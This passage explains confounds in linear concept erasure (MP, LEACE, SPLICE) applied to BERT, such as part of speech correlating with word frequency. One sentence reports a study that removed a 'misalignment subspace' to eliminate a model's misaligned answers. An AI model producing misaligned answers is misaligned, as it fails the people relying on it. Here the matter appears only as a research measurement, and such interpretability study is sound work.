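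Features correlated with part of speech are the hardest confound to control for. Determiners, for example, are much more frequent than most nouns. Because linear guarding equalises the average of every linear score across tags, MP and LEACE must also erase the average difference in frequency between tags. If BERT uses that difference to predict words, its accuracy will fall even if it doesn't use grammatical category.

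Researchers can reduce the problem by balancing the data, as Canby and colleagues did for their validation probes, or by protecting the correlated feature with SPLICE. Nadaf found that the misalignment subspace overlapped with a direction associated with the model's assistant persona, and instead removed only the part of the subspace orthogonal to that direction. This still reduced misaligned answers to zero, so the overlap could not explain the result.

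All three approaches need the two features to vary independently. Singular and plural nouns occur in every combination, so Canby and colleagues could balance the combinations. Part of speech is harder to separate from word frequency because English has few rare determiners to compare with rare nouns. Elazar and colleagues also caution that BERT may not represent part of speech separately from other properties.
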